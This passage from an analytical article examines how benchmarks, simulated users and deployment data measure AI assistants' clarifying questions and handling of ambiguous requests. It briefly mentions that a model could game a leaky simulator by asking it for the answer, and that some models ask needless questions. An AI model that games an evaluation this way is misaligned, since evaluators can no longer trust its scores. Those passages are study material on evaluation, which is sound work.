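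DiscoBench places ambiguities inside a chain of searches. A question might depend on one particular film but mention only its director, who made several. An agent that picks the wrong film will then look up the wrong cast and awards. When Tao and colleagues gave no hint that questions might be ambiguous, the best of 11 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% correctly. With a reminder to watch for ambiguity, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 53.1%, but Claude Opus 4.7 slipped from 39.8% to 38.9%. On versions of the questions without ambiguity, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 81.0%, about twice the 40.8% it scored on the ambiguous versions without the reminder.

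The DiscoBench results also distinguish how often a model asks from how useful its questions are. Qwen3.6-Max asked only about 15 questions across the benchmark, but nearly 90% of them led to progress. MiniMax-M2.7 asked almost nine times as many, and 61% of them led to progress.

BIRD-Interact is harder still. When models had to follow a fixed sequence of questions and answers, the best of seven, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 16.3% of the tasks. When they could decide when to ask and when to consult the database, GPT-5 did best, with 17.0%. These 2025 models also failed for reasons other than ambiguity, such as difficult SQL and the follow-up requests. But GPT-5's questions do seem to have hurt its performance in the fixed sequence, where it came last on the opening requests. It solved significantly more tasks when Huo and colleagues gave it the clarifying exchanges that Qwen-3-Coder and o3-mini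 had conducted.

### What a simulated reply assumes

AmbigQA gives no credit for clarifying questions. In an interactive benchmark, a question helps the model only when the answer brings it closer to the solution.

The benefit of asking can be large in DiscoBench, where agents that searched and then asked at ambiguous points passed 93.4% of the time, averaged over nine models. Agents that guessed at once passed 56.5% of the time, and those that searched repeatedly before guessing passed 51.9%. These figures don't show that the agents that guessed would have passed if they had asked, because agents chose when to ask and may have searched longest on the hardest problems. The 93.4% is also partly due to the benchmark's design, since Tao and colleagues kept only ambiguities that a single clue from the user could resolve, and then wrote clues that resolved them.

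Real users may know less than simulated ones. The simulator in Ambig-SWE can name the files that need changing, which someone reporting a fault often can't do. It replies "I don't have that information" when the complete report lacks an answer, so it sometimes represents a user who doesn't know. But it has every detail that the researchers removed from the report, and a real user may have left those details out because they didn't know them.

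Simulated users also reply at once. If an agent stops to ask a question ten minutes into an hour-long task, a real user may be in a meeting and return to find no further progress. None of the three success rates reflects that delay.

The simulator usually interprets the question correctly, too. A curator who knows the database would understand "Which scoring metric determines urgent care?", but a new colleague who has heard that some artifacts are in bad condition might not. The colleague might reply "the usual one" or name a metric at random.

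BIRD-Interact does allow for limited patience. The number of clarifying turns in its fixed sequence is

turns allowed = number of ambiguities + patience

with patience normally set to 3, so a task with four ambiguities allows seven turns. The model knows how many remain. This discourages endless questions, but the simulator answers the seventh as willingly as the first. In terms of the earlier calculation of when to ask, a question costs nothing until the limit and is impossible afterwards. Real irritation probably grows gradually.

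Finally, the complete request exists before the conversation starts. Even the follow-up request from BIRD-Interact's simulated user is scripted. The traveller driving to Nice is largely undecided, so a simulator would have no complete request to reveal, and a clarifying question could change what the traveller wants.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator may be more cooperative than real users, and say its purpose is to supply information under controlled conditions. It does this well, but its assumptions matter when someone uses the resulting score to predict how a model will do with people.

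### The same tasks with people and with simulators

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service for an airline and an online shop. τ-bench normally uses a simulated customer, but the researchers recruited 451 people instead, gave each of them a customer's written instructions, and had them chat with an agent running on GPT-5.2. Three groups each worked through all 165 tasks, producing 495 conversations. The researchers then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent.

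The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. This 14-point gap is far too large to be chance, since the margin of error for the human figure is about four points, but the typical gap is smaller because 77.8% is the highest of 31 results. The agent did worse with four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate people than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' failure to follow complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

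GPT-4o's simulated customers wrote quite differently from people:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| With a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| With an expression of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| With a change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a person and GPT-4o each played a customer who wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". When it later asked them to identify the order, they replied "I am not sure". GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns, while the person took eight. Some of the extra turns were needed because the agent failed to verify the person's identity at the first attempt.

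Zhou and colleagues turn each such comparison into a similarity score. If *M* is the simulator's value and *H* the human one,

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

For politeness, GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The researchers build an index from 0 to 100 by combining these scores with measures of how closely simulated users match real ones in the agent's success rates and in the ratings they give. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

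The paper concludes that simulators create an "easy mode" by volunteering information, staying polite and never showing real frustration. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish which of these behaviors raises the success rate. The lack of frustration is the least likely cause, because on a subset of 50 tasks, people and GPT-5 mini both used emotional language in 1.3% of their messages.

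Telling a simulator to behave more like a person didn't work. The researchers instructed GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back after mistakes. It became more like people in two ways, being less polite and volunteering less at the start. But it expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, up from 7% without the instructions, while people did so in 6%. Its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

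The human baseline is also limited because the participants were American residents recruited through a website for paid studies, and they were acting out somebody else's problem. A person who has actually missed a flight might be far more forthcoming or far angrier.

### Coding and writing conversations

Customer service tasks have fixed goals, unlike much of what people ask assistants for. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) studied 24 simulators in conversations about coding and writing. They used a language model to extract each user's goal from 5,000 WildChat conversations, then gave each goal to every simulator.

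They compared whole populations of users. A language model described each user's behaviour, including how they made requests, gave background information and responded to the assistant. The researchers then sorted the descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour. If *P* and *Q* are the shares of real and simulated users in each group, and *M* is the average of the two, the gap is

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*)

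summed over all the groups. The gap is 0 if the real and simulated users are spread over the groups in the same way. This catches a failure that averages can hide, such as a simulator whose users are all moderately vague when real users are either very vague or very precise.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
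| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, fine-tuned on real users' messages | 0.349 | 0.411 |

Every simulator differed from real users much more than real users differed from one another, and nearly all did worse on writing than on coding. UserLM-8b had the best writing result of the 24, but its training data overlaps with the test conversations. Mehri and colleagues also found that pairing simulators with different habits produced a more realistic mix than either alone.

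This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The simulated users talked to Qwen3.5-122B, a recent model, while WildChat's users talked to older versions of ChatGPT. People correct and rephrase more when an assistant is worse, so some of the gap may come from the difference in assistants. This affects all 24 simulators alike, so it shouldn't much change how they compare with each other.

Simulators came relatively close to real users in how they phrased requests and supplied background information, but were further off in style and in the kinds of conversational moves they made, such as informing, requesting or agreeing. A simulator may therefore be better at producing a realistically vague request than at responding realistically to what the assistant does next.

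A simulator's realism also depends on the task. HumanLM-opinion, a model fine-tuned to imitate people, nearly tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro for the smallest gap on coding, at 0.247, but scored only 46.9 out of 100 in the customer service study. Evidence that a simulator is realistic in one kind of conversation therefore only weakly supports using it in another.

### Whether people mind the questions

An agent's score on τ-bench indicates very little about whether users found its questions a burden. After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had asked too many clarifying questions, too few or about the right number, and how much effort it took to answer them. The responses were distributed almost identically whether τ-bench had marked the conversation as a success or a failure.

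Having a language model rate conversations in the user's place doesn't solve this. When GPT-5.1 rated the participants' conversations, it scored the experience more positively than they did. Its average rating for willingness to use the agent again was 0.83 points higher than theirs on a five-point scale.

People may also need the question explained. On the 50-task subset, they used phrases such as "what do you mean?" in 0.8% of their messages, and the standard GPT-5 mini simulator never did. The agent in these tasks was GPT-5.2, and its questions concerned names and order numbers. Such replies might be more common with questions about database metrics.

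These results can't show how often people would ignore a clarifying question, because the participants were paid to finish the conversation. A company could measure that by choosing a certain kind of vague request and having its assistant ask a clarifying question to a random half of the users who send it and answer the rest directly. It could then compare how many users in each group leave, how many get what they need and how they rate the exchange. The comparison should include users who never reply to the question, since leaving them out would make asking look better than it is.

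### What an assistant learns from its simulator

Developers also use simulators to train assistants, and an assistant can adapt to a simulator's habits that real users don't share. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small model, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model instructed to act as a user. Another was the same language model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat.

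The researchers then recruited 283 people to work on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each person chatted with two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better response each time. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one in 50.6% of choices, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one in 58.1% of choices, and to the one trained with the role-playing simulator in 57.3%.

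Larger role-playing models didn't produce significantly better assistants in automatic tests, but larger fine-tuned simulators did. Suh and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more fluently but no more like typical users. The other two studies also found that more capable models aren't reliably better simulators, although Zhou and colleagues saw some improvement within the GPT series.

The experiment covered writing assistance in general and didn't measure clarifying questions separately. But if an assistant learns when to ask from simulated users who always reply promptly and fully, its training will favour questions that real people would skip or answer in a few words.

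### Whether simulators still rank models correctly

A developer choosing between two models may not care that both scores are too high. If simulators make every model look 14 points better, the best model still comes first. More generally, a model's simulated success rate is

simulated rate = real rate + *b* + *e*

where *b* is the bias that all models share and *e* is the part specific to that model. Only differences in *e* can change the order.

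Clarifying questions are a likely source of such differences. Suppose one model asks "What else should I know?" and another asks three specific questions. A simulator might answer the broad question with all the information it was given, while a person might reply "not sure". To use invented numbers, the first model could then score 78% with simulators and 58% with people, and the second 76% and 66%. Testing with simulators would overestimate both models and rank the first higher, even though the second does better with people.

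Huo and colleagues ran the most direct test. They had human experts play the user for seven models on 100 BIRD-Interact tasks, then compared each model's success rate with its rate when a simulator played the user. The correlation was 0.84 for their own GPT-4o simulator, which first classified each question as one it should answer or refuse, and 0.61 for an ordinary GPT-4o simulator.

The correlation of 0.84 supports using simulators to rank models, but seven models is a very small sample. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.98 for that correlation, and from about −0.27 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.61. The simulators could therefore rank models very well or poorly, and the data don't establish that the new simulator ranks them better than the ordinary one. A correlation between success rates can also be high even when models with similar rates swap places. Database experts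 also probably give clearer answers than most users would.

The more restricted simulator is also preferable because an ordinary one often reveals parts of the solution, so a model could rise in the ranking by asking for the answer. On a test set of 2,100 questions, ordinary simulators responded inappropriately to as many as 67.4% of the questions they should have refused, such as requests for the correct SQL. The restricted design reduced this to as little as 2.7%.

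The training experiment is less favourable to simulators. Suh and colleagues had language models grade the three assistants' conversations with both kinds of simulator, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| | Untrained | Trained with role-playing simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade with the role-playing simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Grade with the fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
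| People's preference over the untrained assistant | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

In tests with the role-playing simulator, the two trained assistants look equally good and far better than the untrained one. People saw no improvement in the role-play-trained assistant and a modest improvement in the other. Tests with the fine-tuned simulator correctly put the best assistant ahead of the other two, but they also show a 12-point gain for the role-play-trained assistant that people didn't notice.

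This is a hard test, because two of the assistants had been trained on the simulators in the table and rewarded for high scores from the same graders. Some of the false gain may come from the graders rather than the simulated users. Models that have not been exposed to a benchmark's simulator could fare better in a ranking, but there will be fewer such models as more developers train with simulated users.

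The study with the largest human sample can't show whether simulators rank agents the way people do, since all 451 people talked to the same agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing many agents with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. But with success rates around 64%, reliably detecting a 10-point difference between two agents would take about 360 human conversations per agent, and a 5-point difference about 1,450. Giving both agents the same tasks would reduce these numbers somewhat.

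## What a benchmark score supports concluding about a deployed assistant

A company that wants to know how often its assistant will ask clarifying questions needs a rate for the requests its own users send. That rate depends on how common each type of request is and how the assistant handles each type.

### From a benchmark rate to a deployed rate

Suppose the company sorts its traffic into *n* types of request. Let *π* be a type's share of the traffic, and *r* the share of requests of that type on which the assistant asks a question. The overall asking rate is then a weighted average of the same form as a benchmark's average score:

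R = π₁r₁ + π₂r₂ + … + πₙrₙ

The formula works equally well for other behaviours, such as guessing without telling the user.

A benchmark can supply the values of *r* only if it includes every type of request that occurs in the traffic and, within each type, the assistant behaves in the product as it did in the test. If both conditions hold, the company can weight the benchmark's results to match its traffic.

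If the benchmark includes every type but the other condition fails, the error has two parts. Let *B* be the benchmark's overall rate, *b* a type's share of the benchmark and *m* the rate measured for that type. Then

R − B = Σ (π − b) × m + Σ π × (r − m)

The first sum is the effect of the benchmark's wrong proportions, and the second is the effect of different behaviour in the product.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of a benchmark's items resemble the question about the Harry Potter film and 10% resemble the request for a wedding speech. The model asks a clarifying question for 5% of the first type and 40% of the second, so its benchmark rate is 8.5%. In real traffic, the proportions are 20% and 80%, which would raise the rate to 33%. But the product's instructions discourage questions, so the assistant asks about only 20% of the speech requests, and the real rate is 17%. The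 benchmark rate is 8.5 points too low because of two larger errors that partly cancel. The benchmark's mix of requests makes its rate 24.5 points too low, and the absence of the product's instructions makes it 16 points too high.

Each type also has to be narrow enough for one rate to describe it. In Kucia and Gawlik's tests, search systems did worse on students' questions than on generated ones in six of the seven largest topics that both sets covered. The exception was class schedules, where short questions easily matched the main timetable page. Giving each topic its correct weight would therefore not have closed the gap. Length and wording mattered within a topic, so a type such as "questions about exams" would be too broad.

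Often a benchmark leaves out most types altogether. Suppose that benchmark-like requests make up 20% of traffic, about the share of ChatGPT messages that seek information, and that the model asks about 5% of them. They contribute 1 percentage point to the overall rate. The other 80% of requests could contribute anywhere from 0 to 80 points, so the overall asking rate could be anywhere from 1% to 81%. If *q* is the share of traffic that the benchmark covers, the limits are

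q × r ≤ R ≤ q × r + (1 − q)

The range is always as wide as the untested share of traffic. With a million more benchmark questions of the same type, the estimate of *r* would be almost perfect, but the range would still be 80 points wide.

The upper limit of 81% is implausible, since an assistant would have to ask a clarifying question about every request outside the benchmark to reach it. A developer who is confident that the assistant asks about at most 30% of those requests can lower the limit to 25%, but most of the precision then comes from the developer's judgement, not the benchmark. A random sample of 400 real requests would be much better evidence. If the assistant asked about 5% of them, the margin of error would be about two percentage points.

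### How often a flag is right

The usefulness of an ambiguity detector depends on what share of requests are ambiguous. Suppose a detector flags 75% of ambiguous questions and 50% of clear ones, which is close to GPT-4.1's performance in *Knowing but Not Showing*. If 500 of 1,000 questions are ambiguous, it flags 375 ambiguous questions and 250 clear ones, so 60% of its flags are right. If only 100 are ambiguous, it flags 75 ambiguous questions and 450 clear ones, so about 14% of its flags are right.

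In general, if *a* is the share of questions that are ambiguous, *s* the share of those that the detector flags and *f* the share of clear questions that it flags,

share of flags that are right = a × s / (a × s + (1 − a) × f)

The same detector would be right in 31% of its flags under the lower estimate from chat logs (23%) and 82% under the higher one (75%). A company that doesn't know which estimate is closer to its own traffic can't tell whether an assistant that asked a clarifying question at every flag would mostly help users or mostly annoy them.

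For 60% of its flags to be right when a tenth of questions are ambiguous, the detector could flag no more than about 6% of clear questions. Many ambiguity benchmarks are roughly half ambiguous, so a detector can score well on them while raising far too many false alarms for everyday use.

### What changes behaviour within a type of request

Developers can change how often a model asks clarifying questions by changing its system prompt, the instructions it receives before the user's first message. The prompt made a large difference for some models in the tests on shortened software reports, so a benchmark result with one prompt is weak evidence about a product that uses another.

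Training also affects whether an assistant asks for clarification. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reports that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. This guidance shows what Anthropic wants, but no one could use it to calculate how often Claude will ask. A customer who runs Claude unattended overnight, for example, has good reason to tell it to make a sensible assumption and continue.

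A score from single questions may not apply to the same model several messages into a conversation, or to users who don't want to answer clarifying questions. Earlier messages can fill in missing details, but they also give the assistant more to track. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) tested models in multi-turn conversations with several kinds of simulated user. Most models did reasonably well on the first turn, but accuracy fell sharply on the second and even more steeply on the third. Results were also poor with users who refused to answer, because the models tended to ask too many questions.

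Some products also give the assistant a memory of earlier conversations, which a model on a benchmark doesn't have. Memory can make a clarifying question unnecessary, but it can also lead the assistant to guess wrong. For example, if a user with two sisters asks for a speech for her sister's wedding, the assistant might wrongly assume she means the sister she mentioned last year.

Search tools can settle an ambiguity or reveal one. Lee and colleagues tested methods for detecting ambiguity with no supporting text, with passages from an automatic search, and with passages chosen by people. One method, APA, trains a model on labels based on how much its own answers vary. Using Qwen2.5-14B, APA ranked second by F1 on ambiguous questions when given no passages, but seventh when given automatic search results. A method that prompts the model to reason through a list of question types rose from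 seventh to second.

That comparison may also reflect a change in the questions. One method flagged nearly every clear question in all three conditions, yet its F1 on ambiguous questions rose from 49.7 without passages to 54.3 with search results and 65.0 with chosen passages. If it flagged nearly everything, its F1 should have stayed the same unless the share of ambiguous questions changed. Such a change may partly explain why the ranking of the methods changed.

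Product design also affects who makes a decision and when. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode and an option to approve its actions automatically. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry describes the agent in plan mode as most like a simple chatbot, while with automatic approval it can take several steps without the user's permission. So the same vague request could lead to a discussion in one mode and changed files in the other.

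### How often deployed assistants ask

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) measured clarification in real conversations. They used GPT-4o mini to label the turns in English conversations from WildChat and from Bing Chat, a Microsoft service that used OpenAI models. For comparison, they labelled conversations from MultiWOZ, in which one person plays the assistant and another the user.

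| Share of turns in which | AI assistant | Human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| the assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| the user clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| the user corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| the user restates a request | 5% | 4% |
| the assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

The paper's abstract describes language models as three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification, but the humans in that comparison are the AI assistants' own users. The people who played assistants clarified in 2% of their turns, the same share as the AI assistants, so a 2% rate is not in itself evidence of a fault. It may be too low for the requests in WildChat, which are more varied than the tasks in MultiWOZ, but the rate alone isn't enough to show that.

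Users' corrections are better evidence of a problem. People corrected AI assistants six times as often as they corrected human ones, and in 10.7% of WildChat sessions, users restarted a request from the previous half hour. But users can also correct an assistant that understood the request and answered it badly. The researchers warn that differences between the datasets make them hard to compare directly.

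The 45% in the last row may include some sensible handling of ambiguity. For example, an assistant that gives both release dates for the Harry Potter film arguably gives more than the user asked for.

The 2% figure is also less certain than it looks. Three of the researchers labelled ten conversations from each dataset to check GPT-4o mini's labels, and the annotators' early disagreements were largely about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. A sample that small would contain only a handful of clarifying questions from assistants. If the model wrongly labelled 1% of the other turns as clarifications, about half of the reported clarifications would be errors.

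Anthropic analysed 500,000 interactive sessions of Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and also more often than people interrupted it. According to a blog summary of the study by Cosmic, a software vendor, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

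The 16.4% would be easy to misread as the share of turns in which Claude found the request ambiguous. Anthropic sorted the reasons why Claude stopped:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
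| To get approval before acting | 11% |

If the clarification rate counts all these stops, and the same proportions hold for the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to clarify a vague request in about 2% of turns. Also counting choices between approaches would give about 8%. The higher figure may be fairer, since a choice between two designs often arises from something the user didn't specify.

Anthropic takes the higher rate of questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the rate. Claude also sorted the data, and privacy rules prevented people from checking the conversations. The study is therefore good evidence that a deployed agent asks more questions on harder tasks, but it doesn't establish how many of those questions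 were worth asking.

An overall rate can also change when the model does not. If Claude asks for clarification in 16.4% of turns on complex tasks and 7% of all other turns, an increase in complex tasks from 10% to 30% of turns raises the overall rate from 7.9% to 9.8%. Such shifts are likely because Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

Users also change how they work with an assistant as they gain experience. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Users may therefore prefer an agent that asks first when they are new, and later prefer one that starts work and accepts corrections.

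### Whether scores track use

No published study seems to have correlated models' scores on ambiguity benchmarks with how the same models behave in deployed products. The closest is a study by Kucia and Gawlik, but it concerns search results and surveyed students rather than analyzing live traffic.

Shaikh and colleagues built a benchmark, RIFTS, from real requests. They trained a small model on WildChat to predict, from a user's message alone, how the user would react to the assistant's reply. They then chose the messages for which the model's predictions were correct and most confident. RIFTS has 1,740 requests in four groups of roughly equal size. The assistant being tested should ask a follow-up question in one group, ask for clarification in two, and answer without asking anything in the fourth.

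Models handled 96% of the requests in the fourth group correctly and about 2% of the others. The three OpenAI models and two Claude models the researchers tested scored between 24% and 27% overall, about what a model would get by never asking anything. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Real users sent the requests in RIFTS, but Shaikh and colleagues chose the proportion of each type. Three-quarters of the items call for a clarifying question, and nothing suggests that the same is true of WildChat as a whole. Some labels are also debatable. RIFTS labels "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification, although many users would be happy with a list of common causes. The labels depend partly on how users reacted to the older models behind WildChat, and someone who had to correct one of those models might not need to correct a better one.

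Prompting Llama 3.1 8B to ask questions raised its score to 54%. The researchers added the prompt only when their model predicted that the user would need to follow up, clarify or correct something. A model of the same kind had also selected the test items, so the result is better evidence that Llama can ask questions when prompted than that a product could identify when to add the prompt.

Figures from a benchmark and a deployed product may not measure the same thing. Anthropic cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, 99.9% of turns ended within about 42 minutes. METR's figure describes how long a person would need and Anthropic's describes how long the agent ran, so the gap between them doesn't show that the agent achieved only a fraction of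 its potential. Similarly, how often an assistant detects ambiguity on a benchmark is a different measure from how often it asks users for clarification, since it may detect an ambiguity and sensibly answer anyway.

A proper comparison would require benchmark scores for a set of assistants and a random sample of each one's traffic, with human labels for whether each request needed a clarifying question and whether the assistant asked one. With ten assistants, even a correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.92. Few organisations have access to the traffic of ten assistants, but a company could compare successive models within one product, or a service that offers several companies' models could assign them to users at random.

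### Whether benchmarks agree with one another

Without such a study, researchers can at least check whether different benchmarks lead to the same conclusions. Bowman and Dahl argue that a clear improvement on a fully valid benchmark should come with a similar improvement on any other reasonable test of the same task and kind of text. If the benchmarks disagreed, at least one of them would be a poor guide to real use. Even if they agreed, they might not predict real use, because they could share the same flaws.

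QuireQA seems well suited to such a check because its questions come from four sources, but Lee and colleagues report results by class of question, not by source. Their detector, ARCHIVE, checks for contradictions among a question's possible answers. With Qwen2.5-14B, it reached an F1 of almost 100 on visibly ambiguous questions and 66 on questions whose ambiguity depends on world knowledge.

Whether a question is labelled ambiguous depends largely on its source. About 94% of the queries from the ORCAS search collection are visibly ambiguous, and about 94% of the instructions that people wrote to train a model are clear but open-ended. A program that recognised each question's source and gave that source's more common label would score an F1 of 86 on ambiguous questions and 88 on unambiguous ones. ARCHIVE scored 89 and 90. It may well have detected ambiguity as intended, but a high combined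 score could also come from recognising writing style, since a fragment such as "what is the" doesn't look like a carefully written instruction.

Tests on the factual questions alone avoid much of this problem. Lee and colleagues ran nine detection methods on these questions and on AmbigTriviaQA, a set of 1,000 questions, half of them ambiguous. GPT-4o made the ambiguous ones by removing details from quiz questions. For example, it changed "Who directed Back to the Future?" to "Who directed that movie?"

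Spearman's rank correlation is one way to compare how the two sets order the methods. If *d* is the difference between a method's two ranks and *n* is the number of methods,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n³ − n)

A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. Applied to the published scores, with a small correction for ties, the formula gives:

| Measure used for ranking | LLaMA-2-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
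|---|---|---|
| F1 on ambiguous questions | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Average of F1 on ambiguous and unambiguous questions | 0.69 | 0.75 |

When methods are ranked by F1 on ambiguous questions, APA falls from second place on the factual QuireQA questions to eighth with Qwen and ninth with LLaMA on AmbigTriviaQA. The rankings on the two datasets agree much better when they use the average of the two F1 scores, because F1 on ambiguous questions alone rewards a method for flagging every question as ambiguous. Such a method has an F1 of 2*a* / (1 + *a*), where *a* is the share of ambiguous questions. One of the nine methods apparently did this with Qwen. It scored 49.7 on QuireQA and 66.7 on AmbigTriviaQA, as expected if about a third of the first set and half of the second were ambiguous, and it outranked methods that tried to tell ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones.

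Nine methods are too few for a precise estimate, and they are detection methods built on two small models rather than competing assistants. The test sets are also small. Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand items, but QuireQA's factual test portion has 218. Still, ARCHIVE ranks first on both sets with both models, although it was trained only on QuireQA, so a large enough advantage on one set can carry over to another.

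Dutta and colleagues tested stronger models on AmbigQA, AMBROSIA's database questions and nvBench 2.0, a set of ambiguous requests for charts. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave more correct final answers than two smaller open models on all three benchmarks, but which of the two did better varied. Claude led on AmbigQA by 65.1% to 63.5%, GPT-5.4 led on AMBROSIA by 66.2% to 53.5%, and they tied on nvBench 2.0.

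The effect of a prompt also differed across benchmarks. The table gives the share of GPT-5.4's conversations with no wrong assumptions and no needless questions.

| Benchmark | No guidance | Told to ask | Selective advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 31.8% | 24.6% | 39.5% |
| AMBROSIA | 36.0% | 17.4% | 44.8% |
| nvBench 2.0 | 19.9% | 29.6% | 32.0% |

A developer would reject the instruction to ask after testing it on AMBROSIA but adopt it after testing it on nvBench 2.0. This may be because nvBench 2.0's chart requests leave more points to settle, an average of 1.55 compared with 1.16 in AMBROSIA, so a question is more likely to be useful. GPT-5.4 also hardly ever repeated itself on the chart requests.

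Selective advice helped on all three benchmarks. But the researchers had developed it by reviewing 600 conversations from those benchmarks, so the consistent gain is only moderate evidence that it would help elsewhere. They also designed their simulated user to supply information in a controlled way, not to imitate real people.

Some findings can't be checked on a second benchmark because models do too badly on it. *Correct-Detect* (2025) found that models that detected more ambiguity tended to resolve the clear cases less accurately on AmbiCoref, a dataset that tests whether models can work out who or what a word refers to. The researchers then tried AmbiEnt, where models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models detected between 0% and 21% of the ambiguous cases in that dataset, too few for a trade-off to appear.

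Benchmarks may also disagree because their makers decide differently when a request needs clarification. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, combined two approaches to produce training data. One has several models answer a request, groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy

E = −Σ p × log p

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. A request needs clarification if *E* is at least 0.45. If eight of ten models gave the cinema date for the Harry Potter film and two gave the premiere, *E* would be 0.50 with natural logarithms, and the question would need clarification. If nine gave the cinema date, *E* would be 0.33 and it wouldn't.

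The other approach has a model read the request and judge whether essential information is missing. The two approaches can conflict. Models may give different answers to a request that is answerable under reasonable assumptions, or similar answers to one that lacks essential information, such as the same generic wedding speech. Yang and colleagues had another model settle these conflicts. If two benchmarks each used a different one of these approaches alone, they would give such requests opposite labels, and an assistant couldn't do well on those requests in both.

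### Which claims a score can support

A developer needs only a few correctly labelled cases to show that a model has a particular failure. For example, if the model repeatedly gives a film's premiere date as though it were the only release date, the developer has found a failure, however rare such questions are. To show that the deployed assistant fails in the same way, the developer has to repeat the cases with the product's own prompt and tools.

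Claims about the effects of training require evidence from outside the training data. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), researchers trained models on AMBROSIA and then tested them, without further training, on AmbiQT, another set of database questions. They think transfer is possible because the two datasets share some types of ambiguity. A gain on AmbiQT would therefore support a claim about similar database questions, but would be weak evidence about unrelated requests, such as for a wedding speech.

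The claim that users benefit is the hardest to support, even with data from real use. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Both results are encouraging, but the models, the product and the staff's experience were all changing at once, so the figures don't isolate the effect of better clarifying questions.

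| Claim | Evidence it needs | Do current benchmarks supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| One model handles ambiguity better than another | The same order on several independent benchmarks, confirmed with real users | Partly. Large gaps between models tend to recur, but close rankings often change, and tests of several models with real users are rare. |
| A model has a particular failure | A few correctly labelled cases, repeated in the product | Yes for the model under test conditions. The product needs its own check. |
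| An assistant asks about a given share of requests | A random sample of its traffic, or a rate for every type of request, measured in the product and weighted by traffic | No. They leave out many types of request and the product's own conditions. |
| A training change improves how an assistant handles ambiguity | A comparison of the old and new models on requests unlike the training data, then with users | Partly. Some test transfer to a similar dataset, but few include people. |
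| Users are better off | A randomised comparison of what users achieve and how they rate the exchange, including those who leave without replying | No. Completing a simulated task is at best indirect evidence. |
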